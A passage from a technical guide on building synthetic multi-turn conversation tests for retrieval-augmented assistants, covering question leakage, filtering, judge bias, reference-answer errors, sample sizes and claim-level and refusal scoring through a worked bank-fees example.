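| 3 | Would I pay that on the Plus account? | P3, P4 | P1, P2, P3, P4 | You'd pay the £1.50 but not the 2.75%. |

P2 mentions cash machines without giving a price, which prompts the question in turn 2. P3 then mentions Plus accounts, which prompts turn 3. In both turns, the answer is on a page the question writer hasn't seen.

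Suppose the last search had returned P3 and P5 instead. The assistant could say only that different charges apply to Plus accounts, and the test would store that as the reference answer. It would then mark a better assistant wrong for finding P4 and giving the correct charges. The generator's search therefore limits how good a system the test can accurately measure, and the test may favour systems that search in the same way. To reduce this risk, the developer can write the reference answer from many more passages than the tested systems will get, ideally retrieved with more than one search method.

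Even the opening question may not be answerable from the retrieved passages, because the first search may not return the page the question was based on. The developer can add that page to the passages by hand. The search may also return an answer to a question planned as unanswerable, so the developer can assign that label only after the search has run.

The extra passages also make answering harder for the generator. Lee and colleagues used training data from the single-document loop for QuAC and from the retrieval loop for OR-QuAC. Filtering out wrong answers hardly changed the scores on QuAC but raised a Llama 2 model's score on OR-QuAC by almost half. They conclude that the retrieval loop produces noisier conversations, although the filtered data also left out the unanswerable questions, which may account for some of the gain.

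The retrieval loop is probably still worth the extra work for a test because it resembles what a RAG assistant does. Llama 2 13B scored slightly higher on OR-QuAC after training on conversations from the retrieval loop than from the single-document loop, with an F1 of 0.302 against 0.283. The developer should save the search results and supporting sentences for each turn, because the growing pool of passages doesn't show which passages supported each answer.

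### Questions that give away their answers

When the question writer can see the answer, some of it tends to end up in the question. Here are three ways to ask about P4:

| What the question writer sees | Question | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | "Do I still pay £1.50 for cash withdrawals abroad on a Plus account, even without the 2.75% fee?" | The whole answer, so "Yes" is enough |
| P4, with an instruction to leave out the answer | "Which charge for cash withdrawals still applies to Plus customers abroad?" | That a charge still applies, and most of the page's wording |
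| Only turns 1 and 2 | "Would I pay that on the Plus account?" | Nothing |

An assistant that always agrees with its users would get the first question right without reading anything. The second is harder to guess, but its wording matches P4 so closely that even a basic keyword search will find the page. Both questions would make the assistant look better than it is.

This happened in *DocTalk*, where the prompt told the model to make each question "as specific as possible". One question asks when and where a car accident killed Joe Biden's wife and infant daughter and seriously injured his two sons, which leaves only the date and place for the answer. Human reviewers gave *DocTalk* 0.96 out of 1 for specificity and accuracy, against 0.64 for conversations made by dialog inpainting. A developer who picks questions by such ratings could easily favour the ones that reveal the most.

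A stronger model doesn't solve this if it still sees the answer before writing the question. Ginn and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to turn posts from a cooking forum into conversations. To write a follow-up question, the model received the transcript so far and the assistant's next statement. In one conversation about badly seared steaks, that statement was that overcrowding the pan could be to blame. The user's question was "Could cooking too many steaks at once be part of the problem?", so the assistant only had to agree.

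Some real users guess the cause of their problem, sometimes correctly and sometimes wrongly. A question writer working from the correct answer will seldom write a wrong guess by accident, so a plan that calls for users with their own theories should include some wrong ones.

Repeating the planning-stage check, in which the system under test answers without any passages, also catches many leaks. The system should have memorized little from private documents, so if it reliably gets a detailed answer right, the question is the first place to look for a leak. The repeated check should include the earlier turns, because they can leak the answer too.

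### Two models talking, one without the document

The surest way to stop the user side from revealing the document is to withhold it from that side. *Let the LLMs Talk* (Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas, 2023) recreated QuAC's student and teacher with two copies of GPT-4. As in QuAC, only the teacher could see the section they were discussing, and it had to reply with excerpts from that section.

The program used simple checks to keep both sides to the rules. If a question ran to more than 25 words or contained a list, the student had to try again. If an answer wasn't copied exactly from the section, the teacher got a reminder. After too many failed attempts, the program recorded "I cannot find the answer" and moved on. This keeps the conversation going, but in a test it could label answerable questions as unanswerable, because the section may well contain an answer that the teacher failed to copy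 correctly.

After each "I cannot find the answer" reply, the student received a random hint, such as to ask something more general or to change the subject. Such hints make sense if the aim is to get through the section. A bank customer who gets no answer about a fee is more likely to rephrase the question, and a test should include such repeated questions because the pressure may lead the assistant to make something up.

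Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Information-Seeking Conversations from Unlabeled Documents*, directly compared the two arrangements. In one, a model first chose an answer from the passage, and another wrote a question for it. In the other, the question writer had only background information and the conversation so far, and a separate model then looked for the answer. Both question writers used the same kind of model and learned from QuAC:

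| | Human-written QuAC | Question writer sees the answer | Question writer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 17.3% | 1.0% | 19.7% |
| Word overlap with the answer (F1) | 7.0 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Word overlap with earlier answers (F1) | 17.1 | 19.0 | 26.9 |

Hiding the answer from the question writer brought the share of unanswerable questions close to the human level. It hardly changed how many words the question shared with its answer, perhaps because both models had learned from people who couldn't see the text. Without the passage, the question writer borrowed heavily from the assistant's earlier replies. Human judges seemed to like this and rated its conversations above human-written ones for overall adequacy. In a test, though, the repetition would make the questions easier to search for than real ones.

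Hiding the document from the user side makes the reference answers less accurate, because they then depend entirely on what the assistant side finds. Kim and colleagues' judges found the answers more accurate when the question writer had started from a known answer.

A reasonable compromise is to divide the work among three prompts. A planner reads the documents and writes down what the customer wants to know, in the customer's terms, along with the answer and its evidence. The user side gets only the customer's situation and goal, and the assistant side answers from the search results. The developer can then compare that answer with the planner's and look into any disagreement. The division also helps keep the conversation on course, which Ginn and colleagues point out is hard when two models talk freely.

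Hiding the document works only if the user model doesn't already know it, which is another reason to prefer private documents.

Some tools deliberately show the document to the model that writes the user's messages. In *RAG-DIVE* (Brehme, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote these messages from a document and the latest reply of the system under test. For each turn it produced the message, a self-contained version of it, the correct answer and the question type. A second prompt checked all four and sent faulty turns back for rewriting. Every question therefore has a reference answer as soon as it is written, even though the conversation depends on the system's replies.

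The tool accepts only questions that the document answers, so it can't test whether a system says when it can't answer. It also rejects any later question that makes sense on its own. Real users sometimes repeat the name of what they are asking about, so the test will overstate how often a search has to work out what a word like "it" refers to.

### Choosing the generator

Most of the published results come from models that are now old:

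| Work | Year | Models that wrote the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 2022 | T5-XXL, for the questions only |
| Kim and colleagues | 2022 | T5 for questions, Longformer for most answers |
| Abbasiantaeb and Kanoulas | 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | FLAN-T5-XL, for the questions only |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B |
| Lee, Bonab and colleagues | 2025 | Mistral 7B, for the questions only |
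| Brehme, Schmid and colleagues | 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the user's messages |
| Ginn and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| Brehme, Hillebrand and colleagues (2026), in *MH-RAG-DIVE* | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, for the user's messages |

Stronger models are better at following instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 often left out text in brackets when told to copy a sentence exactly, and the program had to allow for these omissions. GPT-5.2 always returned its plans in the chart format that Ginn and colleagues asked for. Newer models can also read much longer texts. Dai and colleagues used only the first six sentences of each passage to save computation, whereas a current model can read all of a bank's terms and conditions before writing a question.

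They also make fewer mistakes. The most recent evidence is *MH-RAG-DIVE*, which adds questions that need two documents to *RAG-DIVE*. The tool picks a passage, finds similar ones in other documents and has a model decide whether any pair shares a topic worth asking about. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the opening question, the cheaper Flash-Lite writes the rest, and GPT-5.6 Luna checks them. Two people reviewed 100 turns and judged 93% correct. They used criteria from Lee and colleagues, whose figure with Mixtral was 73.1%. The reviewers also found that 95% of the opening questions meant to need both passages did need both.

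The generator accounts for only part of that improvement. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected faulty turns and had them rewritten, while Lee and colleagues reported their figure for unfiltered output. The two groups also used different documents and reviewers. But the 7% error rate that remains after automatic checking is still too high for a test comparing assistants whose scores differ by only a few points.

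A strong model also helps when writing the assistant's turns, because good answers lead to better follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues kept the same question writer but varied the model that answered its questions, then trained a search model on the resulting conversations. Only the conversations with the strongest answering model improved the search model.

It is less clear that a stronger model writes more like a person. Annotators scored the users in Ginn and colleagues' conversations 3.98 out of 5 for sounding human, compared with 4.0 for MTRAG's human-written users and 3.25 for its generated ones. But Ginn and colleagues built their conversations from real forum posts, so the users' problems and mistaken beliefs came from real people, which may have helped as much as the model did. The two datasets also covered different topics, the comparison included only 16 conversations from each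 MTRAG set, and MTRAG's generated conversations came from an older and smaller model than GPT-5.2.

Automatic scores can be misleading about how human a simulated user is. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a model judge gave simulated users an average of 0.85 and the reference dialogues 0.77. The simulated users wrote longer, more cooperative messages, which the judge's criteria rewarded, and *ToolTurns* warns against concluding that they were more human. Training a model to be a clear and helpful assistant may even make it worse at playing a vague or impatient customer.

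A stronger generator also can't write questions about circumstances it has never encountered. Given a page about card fees, it will produce sensible questions about card fees, but probably not one from a customer whose card has stopped working at a motorway toll in Portugal and who wants to know whether the toll company or the bank is at fault. Call-centre notes or search logs, where the bank can use them safely, are a better source of such questions than a more expensive model.

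For most tests, it makes sense to use the strongest available model to read the documents and write the reference answers, because mistakes there do the most harm. A cheaper model can write the user's messages if a sample reads well. Shared mistakes are less likely if a model from another family checks the results, as in the work of Brehme, Hillebrand and colleagues. Saving money on the writing matters little because running the test costs much more. In their experiments, writing and checking the conversations took about 91,000 tokens on average, while grading the assistant's replies took 480,000.

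## Checking the conversations and their reference answers

Language models make mistakes when writing test conversations, so the usual approach is to generate more than needed and discard the bad ones, which *LLMs to Support a Domain Specific Knowledge Assistant* (2025) calls "overgenerate and filter". However, many filters also discard good questions that are hard, and a test without hard questions makes every assistant look better than it is.

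### Five checks, cheapest first

Running the cheap checks first avoids paying for a model to verify an answer in a conversation that is missing its last reply.

| Check | What to compare | A fault it should catch at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Format and duplicates | Each record with the required fields, and the questions with one another | Turn 3 has no reference answer |
| Question type | The planned type with the type a second model assigns | A "comparative" question mentions only one account |
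| Evidence | Each claim in the answer with the passages | The answer gives the cash fee as 1.50% instead of £1.50 |
| Unanswerable questions | The question with the whole collection | The savings page answers it |
| Coherence | Each turn with the turns before it | The customer asks for a fee the assistant has just given |

A program can check the format without a model. It can also confirm that every sentence stored as evidence appears in the passage, which catches invented quotations. Many customers may reasonably ask "What about cash withdrawals?", so the program should look for duplicates by comparing self-contained versions of the questions. *It's All Relative!* (2023), which generates search queries, removes any query that has conflicting relevance labels for the same document. In a conversation test, a question with two conflicting reference answers is worth investigating before it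 is deleted, because whatever caused the mistake may have affected other conversations.

The model that labels question types shouldn't see the plan, because it would tend to agree with the plan. If a question intended as a comparison turns out to be a good direct question, the developer can relabel it and count it towards the quota for direct questions.

The judge prompt from Lee and colleagues is a good starting point for checking the evidence. The judge splits an answer into parts and accepts it only if every part addresses the question and is confirmed by the document. For "You'd pay the £1.50 but not the 2.75%", it would have to verify two claims. Their instructions for human annotators were looser and allowed extra information that didn't contradict the main answer. Under that rule, the reply about the Forth Bridge that adds the engineers' names would pass, although the names aren't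 in the passage. A faithfulness test needs the stricter rule, but even that can let incomplete answers through. For example, the card charges page fully supports "There's a 2.75% fee", but the answer is incomplete for a customer who wants cash.

Unanswerable questions are the hardest to check. Lee and colleagues suggest judging whether a question is answerable from the passages that the search returned, but a search that missed the answer once will probably miss it again. The developer can measure how often the search misses an answer by running it on questions with a known source page. Suppose 8 of the bank's 40 questions labelled unanswerable have an answer somewhere. If the search and judge find 90% of these answers, fewer than one mislabelled question will remain on average. If they find only half, four will remain, and an assistant that finds the right page will lose marks on all four.

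The reply stored with an unanswerable question needs checking too. Lee and colleagues quote a model's reply to a question about how much Deloitte gave to a politician's campaigns. The reply described Deloitte as one of the largest contributors and added that the document gave no amounts. This is more useful than a bare "I don't know", but a check for a stock phrase would reject it.

To check coherence, a judge or a person reads the conversation from the beginning. Every answer in a prefix matters, including those the test doesn't score. If 93% of answers are correct, as in *MH-RAG-DIVE*, and mistakes are independent, a six-turn conversation has a 65% chance of containing no mistakes. If 73.1% are correct, the chance is 15%. When a late turn is faulty, the turns before it may still make a usable shorter conversation.

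### Checking each stage with fixed rules

If the checks run only on finished conversations, the generator may write several turns on top of a mistake. Omar, Mangukiya and Mansour (2025), in *Dialogue Benchmark Generation from Knowledge Graphs with Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, describe Chatty-Gen, a system that checks each stage before the next begins. It works from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples such as (Forth Bridge, opened, 1890). The checks are assertions, meaning fixed rules that the output must satisfy:

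| Stage | What the model writes | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Self-contained questions, each with its triple | Each question names its subject, and each triple exists in the data supplied |
| Queries | A database query to retrieve each answer | At least three queries run correctly and return results that match the data |
| Conversation | The same questions, reworded to follow one another | The opening question makes sense alone, later ones rely on context, and none is a single word such as "his?" |

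By default, Chatty-Gen leaves the answer out of the triples in the prompt, so the question writer can't reveal it. If the output breaks a rule, the model gets the same prompt again, for up to three attempts. After that, Chatty-Gen discards the subject and picks another of the same kind.

With GPT-4o, generating in stages produced a valid conversation for 100% of the subjects tried in YAGO, a general knowledge graph, and 95% in DBLP, which covers computer science publications. A single prompt for everything succeeded for 38% in YAGO and 8% in DBLP. Much of the difference came from formatting. On DBLP, 144 of the single prompt's 204 errors were outputs that the program couldn't parse. Current models follow formats much better, so the advantage of stages is probably smaller now. Even with stages, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded for only 22% of subjects in YAGO and 41% in DBLP.

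Success here means passing Chatty-Gen's own rules. Omar and colleagues also used a model to compare the questions with human-written ones, but only for fluency, clarity and variety.

Dropping a subject does little harm in a graph with millions of them, but the bank may have only one page about overdrafts. If the generator keeps failing on that page because the charges are complicated, customers will probably find them confusing too, so someone should write the conversation by hand. Rules can also check less in ordinary documents. A program can confirm that a quoted sentence is in the passage and that the numbers match, but not that the sentence means what the answer claims.

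### Round-trip filtering

Round-trip filtering tests the meaning by checking that a question leads back to where it came from. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, introduced it for training data. In their example:

1. A model picks the answer "1903" from a passage about Boston playing in the first modern World Series.
2. Another model writes a question for it: "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
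3. A third model reads the passage and the question, without the answer, and predicts an answer.
4. The program keeps the question if the two answers match.

In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 does this alone by answering its own question a second time.

Alberti and colleagues checked a small sample by hand. Of 46 items that passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of 44 that failed. The filter helped, but most of what passed was still wrong, because two models can agree on a bad answer. The filter kept 30% to 40% of all the generated items, so the hand check implies that it discarded between 38% and 49% of the correct ones. Today's models should pass far fewer wrong items and discard far fewer correct ones.

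When questions are meant to train or test search, each one has to retrieve the passage it was written from. *Promptagator* (2022) keeps a question only if a search returns that passage among the top results. *CONVERSER* (2023) applies the same filter to conversations, including all the earlier questions in the search, to remove questions that are nonsensical, ambiguous or unrelated to the passage.

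But the bank wants some ambiguous questions, because real customers ask them. If it has six similar savings accounts and a customer asks "What's the rate?", the search may well return the wrong pages, and the filter will drop the question but keep a version that gives the account's full name. The filter would probably remove most of the 20 underspecified questions in the bank's plan, along with questions from customers who don't know the word "overdraft". The remaining questions are the ones a search engine can already handle, so the assistant's search will look better than it is.

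Matching answers has a similar side effect. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) points out that some high-quality questions are difficult for the filtering model. It suggests keeping the questions and answers to which the generator assigns the highest probability, which seems likely to favour predictable questions even more. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that the filter discarded questions with good answers. Writing two questions for each answer and filtering them separately improved the trained model by about a point. In a test, this would save more of the facts but still favour the easier wording.

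For a test, it seems better to run the filter on the self-contained version of each question and leave the customer's wording unchanged. The developer can also replace the search with a model that judges whether the question and passage match, as *It's All Relative!* does, so that a question doesn't fail just because other pages match it too. Underspecified questions need a different check because they should have several possible answers. A person should review the failures before anyone deletes them, and the developer should record how many questions of each type the filter removes. If it removes 5% of the direct questions and 60% of the underspecified ones, the test no longer has the planned mix of questions.

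### Plausible questions with wrong answers

Only 73.1% of the answers in the 294 conversations from Lee and colleagues were correct, which would have been hard to guess from a quick read. At least two annotators checked each conversation. They judged 96.7% of the questions in the 712 turns plausible, meaning that a real user might ask them, and 96.7% of the conversations with two or more turns coherent. Fluency is therefore poor evidence of correctness, since a model can write a natural question and a confident reply without using the passage correctly.

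The replies were weakest on unanswerable questions. When the documents contained an answer, 83.6% of the replies were correct. Since 14.8% of the questions were unanswerable, the overall accuracy implies that only about one in eight replies to those was correct. A test that used such replies as reference answers would penalise an assistant for saying it didn't know.

The annotators also disagreed about which answers were correct, with agreement between pairs ranging from 42% (50 of 120 judgements) to 90% (45 of 50). Two people who each randomly marked 73.1% of answers correct would agree about 61% of the time, so the pair at 42% probably interpreted the instructions differently. With other annotators, the 73.1% figure might have been several points higher or lower. It is worth having two people label the same 50 answers and discuss their disagreements before the main check.

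### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A model judge can remove many of the wrong answers. Suppose it keeps 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Starting from 73.1% correct, the share of correct answers among those it keeps is

(0.95 × 0.731) / (0.95 × 0.731 + 0.40 × 0.269) ≈ 86.6%

Filtering the answers with one judge halves the error rate but removes about a fifth of them. A second judge with the same rates would raise the share of correct answers to 93.9% if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Running the same model again would help much less because it would mostly keep the same wrong answers.

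Which wrong answers remain matters as much as how many. In the earlier formula, a judge lowers *e*, the share of wrong reference answers, but it can raise *s*, a system's chance of repeating one:

score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e* × *s*

System A gets 85% of the sound questions right (*a* = 0.85) and has *s* = 0.3, perhaps because it comes from the generator's family. System B is better, with *a* = 0.95, and never repeats the generator's mistakes, so *s* = 0. Their scores depend on the judge:

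| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (*e* = 0.269) | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Judge whose mistakes are unrelated to System A's | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| Judge that accepts every mistake System A repeats | 83.7% | 82.3% |

System A, the worse system, ranks first without a judge, and an unrelated judge corrects the order. In the last row, the judge still keeps 40% of the wrong answers, but this 40% includes all of the 30% that System A repeats, so *s* rises to 0.75. System A's undeserved lead is therefore larger than it was without a judge, even though the test has half as many errors.

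Errors in the reference answers can reverse a small lead more easily than a large one. With the same difference in *s*, System B's ten-point advantage in accuracy would disappear only when a quarter of the reference answers were wrong, while a two-point advantage would disappear at about 6%, which is less than the 7% error rate in *MH-RAG-DIVE*.

It is better to take the generator, the judge and the system under test from different model families. A generator unrelated to the system is less likely to share its mistakes, and an unrelated judge is more likely to catch any shared mistakes that remain. Different families can still make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, so the main test is whether generated questions rank systems in the same order as human-written ones. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examines this question.

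### Repairing conversations by hand

People can often repair a faulty answer instead of discarding the whole conversation. *RAGAPHENE A RAG Annotation Platform with Human ENhancements and Edits* (Fadnis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. To create a conversation, an annotator asks a live RAG system a question, then removes irrelevant passages, searches for missing ones, and regenerates or edits the answer before asking the next question.

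Another annotator reviews the finished conversation. The reviewer can edit answers, change which passages count as relevant and correct the labels, then accept or reject the conversation. The reviewer can't change the questions or search for more passages, because later turns might no longer fit.

In a survey, 31 professional annotators rated how much the quality of their conversations would suffer without each feature. Editing answers scored highest, at 4.26 out of 5, followed by highlighting the words that an answer shares with its passages, at 4.13. Reviewers shouldn't rely too much on the highlighting, because a false answer can also share most of its words with a passage. For example, "You won't pay the £1.50 charge for cash withdrawals" is false, but nearly all its words appear on the bank's Plus account page.

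The ban on new passages is a problem for generated conversations. If the generator's search missed the Plus account page, a reviewer may notice that the answer is incomplete but can't attach the missing page. It would be better to let reviewers search, and to end the conversation at the repaired turn if the later turns no longer make sense.

Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, followed two groups who used the tool for about a year. Seven internal annotators could talk to the researchers directly and earned an hourly wage. Forty external annotators received feedback through an intermediary, and their pay depended on how many of their conversations passed review. The researchers also generated conversations with the method from Lee and colleagues. The internal annotators then reviewed samples from all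 three sources:

| | Internal | External | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns, before review | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Different relevant passages per conversation, before review | 17.1 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| Accepted | 110 of 127 (87%) | 173 of 251 (69%) | 53 of 75 (71%) |

Reviewers accepted the generated conversations about as often as the external group's, even though the external annotators' company had already rejected 309 of their first 800 conversations. But the acceptance rate for the generated conversations has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the reviewers may have preferred their own group's work.

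Many of the accepted conversations also needed repair. In each generated one, reviewers edited an average of two answers, roughly a third, and they marked more than half of the stored passages as irrelevant. They couldn't fix the lack of variety because they couldn't add passages.

Automatic warnings about problems such as too few different passages poorly predicted which conversations reviewers would reject. At least one warning appeared on 74% of the rejected external conversations and 60% of the accepted ones. The warnings are useful for directing a reviewer's attention but not for rejecting conversations automatically.

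The internal annotators took 60 to 75 minutes to write a conversation and 30 to 45 minutes to review one. At those speeds and acceptance rates, getting 200 good conversations for the bank from generated drafts would take about 140 to 210 hours. Writing and reviewing them all by hand would take about 345 to 460 hours. A current generator should save even more time.

### How many answers to check by hand

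If checking everything would take too long, a random sample can estimate the share of correct reference answers. For a 95% margin of error *m*, the required number of answers is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the expected share of correct answers. This gives the following sample sizes:

| Expected share correct | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
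| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |
| 75% | 289 | 801 | 1,801 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 457 |

A developer with no idea of the error rate should use the 50% row, which requires the largest samples.

The formula assumes the answers are independent, but turns from the same conversation often aren't, because a misread fee in one turn can cause a mistake in the next. The margin of error for the 712 turns from Lee and colleagues would be 3.3 points if all the turns were independent, and 5.1 points if each of the 294 conversations counted as a single observation. Checking one random turn from each of many conversations avoids the problem.

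The formula also works badly when mistakes are very rare. If a reviewer finds none in *n* answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A reviewer who finds no mistakes in 100 answers therefore can't rule out an error rate of 3%, and would need about 300 answers without a mistake to rule out a rate above 1%.

The bank has only 200 scored turns, so reviewers should check all of them and use sampling for the earlier turns in the prefixes. A test with thousands of scored turns needs a separate sample for each important question type. With the bank's mix of question types, a random sample of 385 turns would contain only about 38 false-premise questions. That is too few to estimate the error rate of their reference answers to within 9 points, even if 90% of those answers were correct. Reviewers should also read some of the conversations that the filters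 rejected, because the accepted ones don't show how many good questions were removed.

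## Running a factuality test on the generated conversations

When the bank runs its 200 conversations, it has to choose which messages the assistant sees before the scored turn. The earlier user messages can come from the stored conversation or from a model that responds to the assistant, and the earlier replies can be the stored ones or ones written by the assistant being tested.

| Way of running the test | User's messages | Earlier replies | What the score measures |
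|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prefix | Stored | Stored | How well the system answers when the conversation has gone well so far |
| Fixed questions | Stored | The system's own | How well it answers after its own replies, mistakes included |
| Live simulated user | Written during the test | The system's own | How well it handles a conversation that it helps to shape |

Suppose the assistant wrongly says in turn 2 that cash withdrawals abroad are free. With a fixed prefix, this doesn't affect turn 3, because the prefix contains the stored reply about the £1.50 charge. With fixed questions, the customer still asks "Would I pay that on the Plus account?", even though the assistant has just said there is no charge. A live user could ask a more sensible question, but then each system gets different questions, and a system that prompts easier ones may score higher.

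MTRAG uses fixed prefixes, and Katsis and colleagues turned every turn of its 110 conversations into a task, for a total of 842. They ran about half of these tasks with three different sets of passages. GPT-4o scored 0.73 when given only the relevant passages, 0.68 when these were mixed with other search results, and 0.66 when given whatever the search returned. A developer can use the same comparison to see how much of a low score is due to the search and how much to the model that reads the results.

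A fixed prefix is probably the best default for comparing two versions of an assistant, since both get exactly the same input.

### Scoring a reply claim by claim

A long reply can be partly right, so graders often split it into claims, check each one against the evidence and calculate the share supported. Suppose the assistant answers the question about the Plus account like this: "On a standard account you pay 2.75% abroad, plus £1.50 for each cash withdrawal. With Plus you don't pay the 2.75% or the £1.50. You can also order euros at any branch."

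| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard customers pay 2.75% abroad | Card charges page | Supported |
| Standard customers also pay £1.50 per cash withdrawal | Cash machines page | Supported |
| Plus customers don't pay the 2.75% | Plus account page | Supported |
| Plus customers don't pay the £1.50 | Plus account page says they do | Contradicted |
| Customers can order euros at any branch | None | Unsupported |

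The evidence supports three of the five claims, so

faithfulness = 3 / 5 = 60%

The last claim counts against faithfulness even if it is true. The percentage gives every claim the same weight, although the mistake about the £1.50 could cost a customer money and the remark about euros probably won't. Contradicted claims are therefore worth reporting separately.

The score also depends on how the grader splits the reply into claims. If the grader treats the two charges on a standard account as one claim, the score drops to two out of four, or 50%. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the grader must replace words like "it" with the name of the account.

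A faithfulness score should check answers against the passages the system actually received. This can lower the score of a good answer. Katsis and colleagues' human-edited reference answers scored 0.86 for faithfulness against the relevant passages, but only 0.67 against the passages from a real search, because the search had missed some of the evidence. The assistant's earlier replies shouldn't count as evidence, since they may be wrong.

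Because a fully supported reply can still be incomplete, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, calculate two shares, using a reference answer as the evidence:

precision = statements that the reference answer supports / all statements in the reply

recall = reference facts that the reply covers / all reference facts

They average each share over all the questions and combine the averages into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the bank's question, the reference answer contains two facts, that Plus customers pay the £1.50 and that they don't pay the 2.75%. The reply gets one of them right, so its recall is 50%. Its precision is 20%, because the reference answer contains nothing about standard accounts or euros, and the F1 is 29%. Scoring against a short reference answer penalises extra information even if it is correct.

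Models usually do both the splitting and the comparing. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, split the replies into statements. On 100 replies, its statement count differed from a human annotator's by 18% on average, mostly because it left several facts in one statement. A smaller Qwen model judged the statements and reached an F1 of 83.6% against the majority verdict of three people. Newer models will probably do better at both steps, but a developer should still check a sample by hand.

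### When the assistant should decline to answer

A refusal contains no claims, so the supported share would be zero divided by zero. Katsis and colleagues first have a model judge decide whether the reply declines to answer, which it gets right over 97% of the time. They then apply this rule:

| | The assistant answers, at least partly | The assistant declines |
|---|---|---|
| The documents answer the question, at least partly | The metric's score | 0 |
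| The documents don't answer it | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable. An assistant that answers everything and averages 0.9 on the 80 answerable questions scores 72%. A more careful assistant declines 15 of the unanswerable questions but also wrongly declines 5 answerable ones. If it averages 0.9 on the 75 answerable questions it attempts, it scores 82.5%.

The rule can give refusals too much weight, because a correct refusal always earns 1 while even a good answer may earn much less. On one of MTRAG's metrics, a formula for how closely a reply matches the reference answer and passages, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 on answerable questions, so one correct refusal counted about as much as two typical answers.

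Partial answers are also a problem, because a reply that says the documents give no figure but adds something relevant, like the one about Deloitte's political contributions, may count as one and earn 0. Reporting separate rates for wrong answers to unanswerable questions and for wrong refusals, alongside the overall score, is safer.

### Automatic scores and human preference

Katsis and colleagues also checked whether their automatic metrics agreed with people. For 159 tasks from 20 conversations, three annotators compared answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the reference set. The table shows how well each metric's ranking matched the annotators' preferences, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship:

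| Metric | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Model judges that see the reference answer | 0.33 |
| Formula based on the reference answer and passages | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness judge without a reference answer | 0.01 |

All three are weak, including the faithfulness judge's 0.01, but that judge did track the annotators' separate ratings of faithfulness. It didn't predict which answer they would prefer, because people also care whether an answer is complete and relevant. The bank can use such a judge to check whether its assistant sticks to the documents, but not to predict which of two assistants its customers will like. Even at 0.33, a small lead on the judges' score is only weak evidence of preference.

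### Letting the system write its own history

*KnowMT-Bench* has fixed questions but no stored replies. Chen, Huang and colleagues collected 801 questions about medicine, finance and law that need answers of about a paragraph. With a model's help, they wrote one to four questions leading up to each, and people checked that these didn't give away the answer. The system under test answers every question in order, but only its last answer is scored. The researchers compared that answer with the one the system gave when asked only the last question.

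Most of the models did worse in conversation. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 fell from 24.0% to 21.2%, and its score for contradicting the reference answer rose from 3.5% to 4.3%. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the number of turns increased, so conversation length alone probably didn't cause the drop.

To test whether the models' own replies were to blame, the researchers replaced the weaker models' earlier answers with GPT-4o's. The weaker models then gave better final answers, which the researchers take as evidence that a model's own history acts as noise. They may well be right, but GPT-4o's replies could also have contained facts that the final answer needed. Correcting only the mistakes in the original replies would be a cleaner test.

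Search made the loss almost disappear for the one small model they tried, Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Set-up | F1, last question alone | F1, in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 19.7% | 17.2% |
| Search on the last question only | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Search on each question in turn | n/a | 43.2% |
| Search at each turn, using the whole conversation so far | n/a | 40.0% |

The differences among the search set-ups are small, apart from the last one. But the result suggests that a RAG assistant may be less affected by its own earlier mistakes than a model answering from memory, since each search gives it another chance to find the right facts.

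Fixed questions work best if they don't depend on one particular reply. "What about cash withdrawals?" makes sense after almost any answer about card fees, but "Why is it so high?" doesn't if the assistant has just said there is no fee. A model judge can flag turns where the question no longer fits, and the developer can leave them out of the score.

### Two causes of worse answers in conversation

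The average drop of 11.7% that Handa and Azad reported in September 2026, when they turned questions into conversations, has two possible causes. Their scores for three forms of each question separate them:

total loss = (original question − all clues in one message) + (all clues in one message − one clue per message)

The first bracket is the effect of rewording the question, which Handa and Azad call being lost in translation. The second is the effect of spreading it over several turns, or being lost in conversation. The balance depends heavily on the search method. In this table, the losses are in F1 points, and a minus sign means a gain:

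| Search method | Loss from rewording | Loss from spreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The new wording hurt keyword search most, but keyword search recovered part of the loss over several turns, probably because each new search could find passages the single search had missed. HippoRAG has a model pick out the names in a question before it searches, which may be why the wording affected it less.

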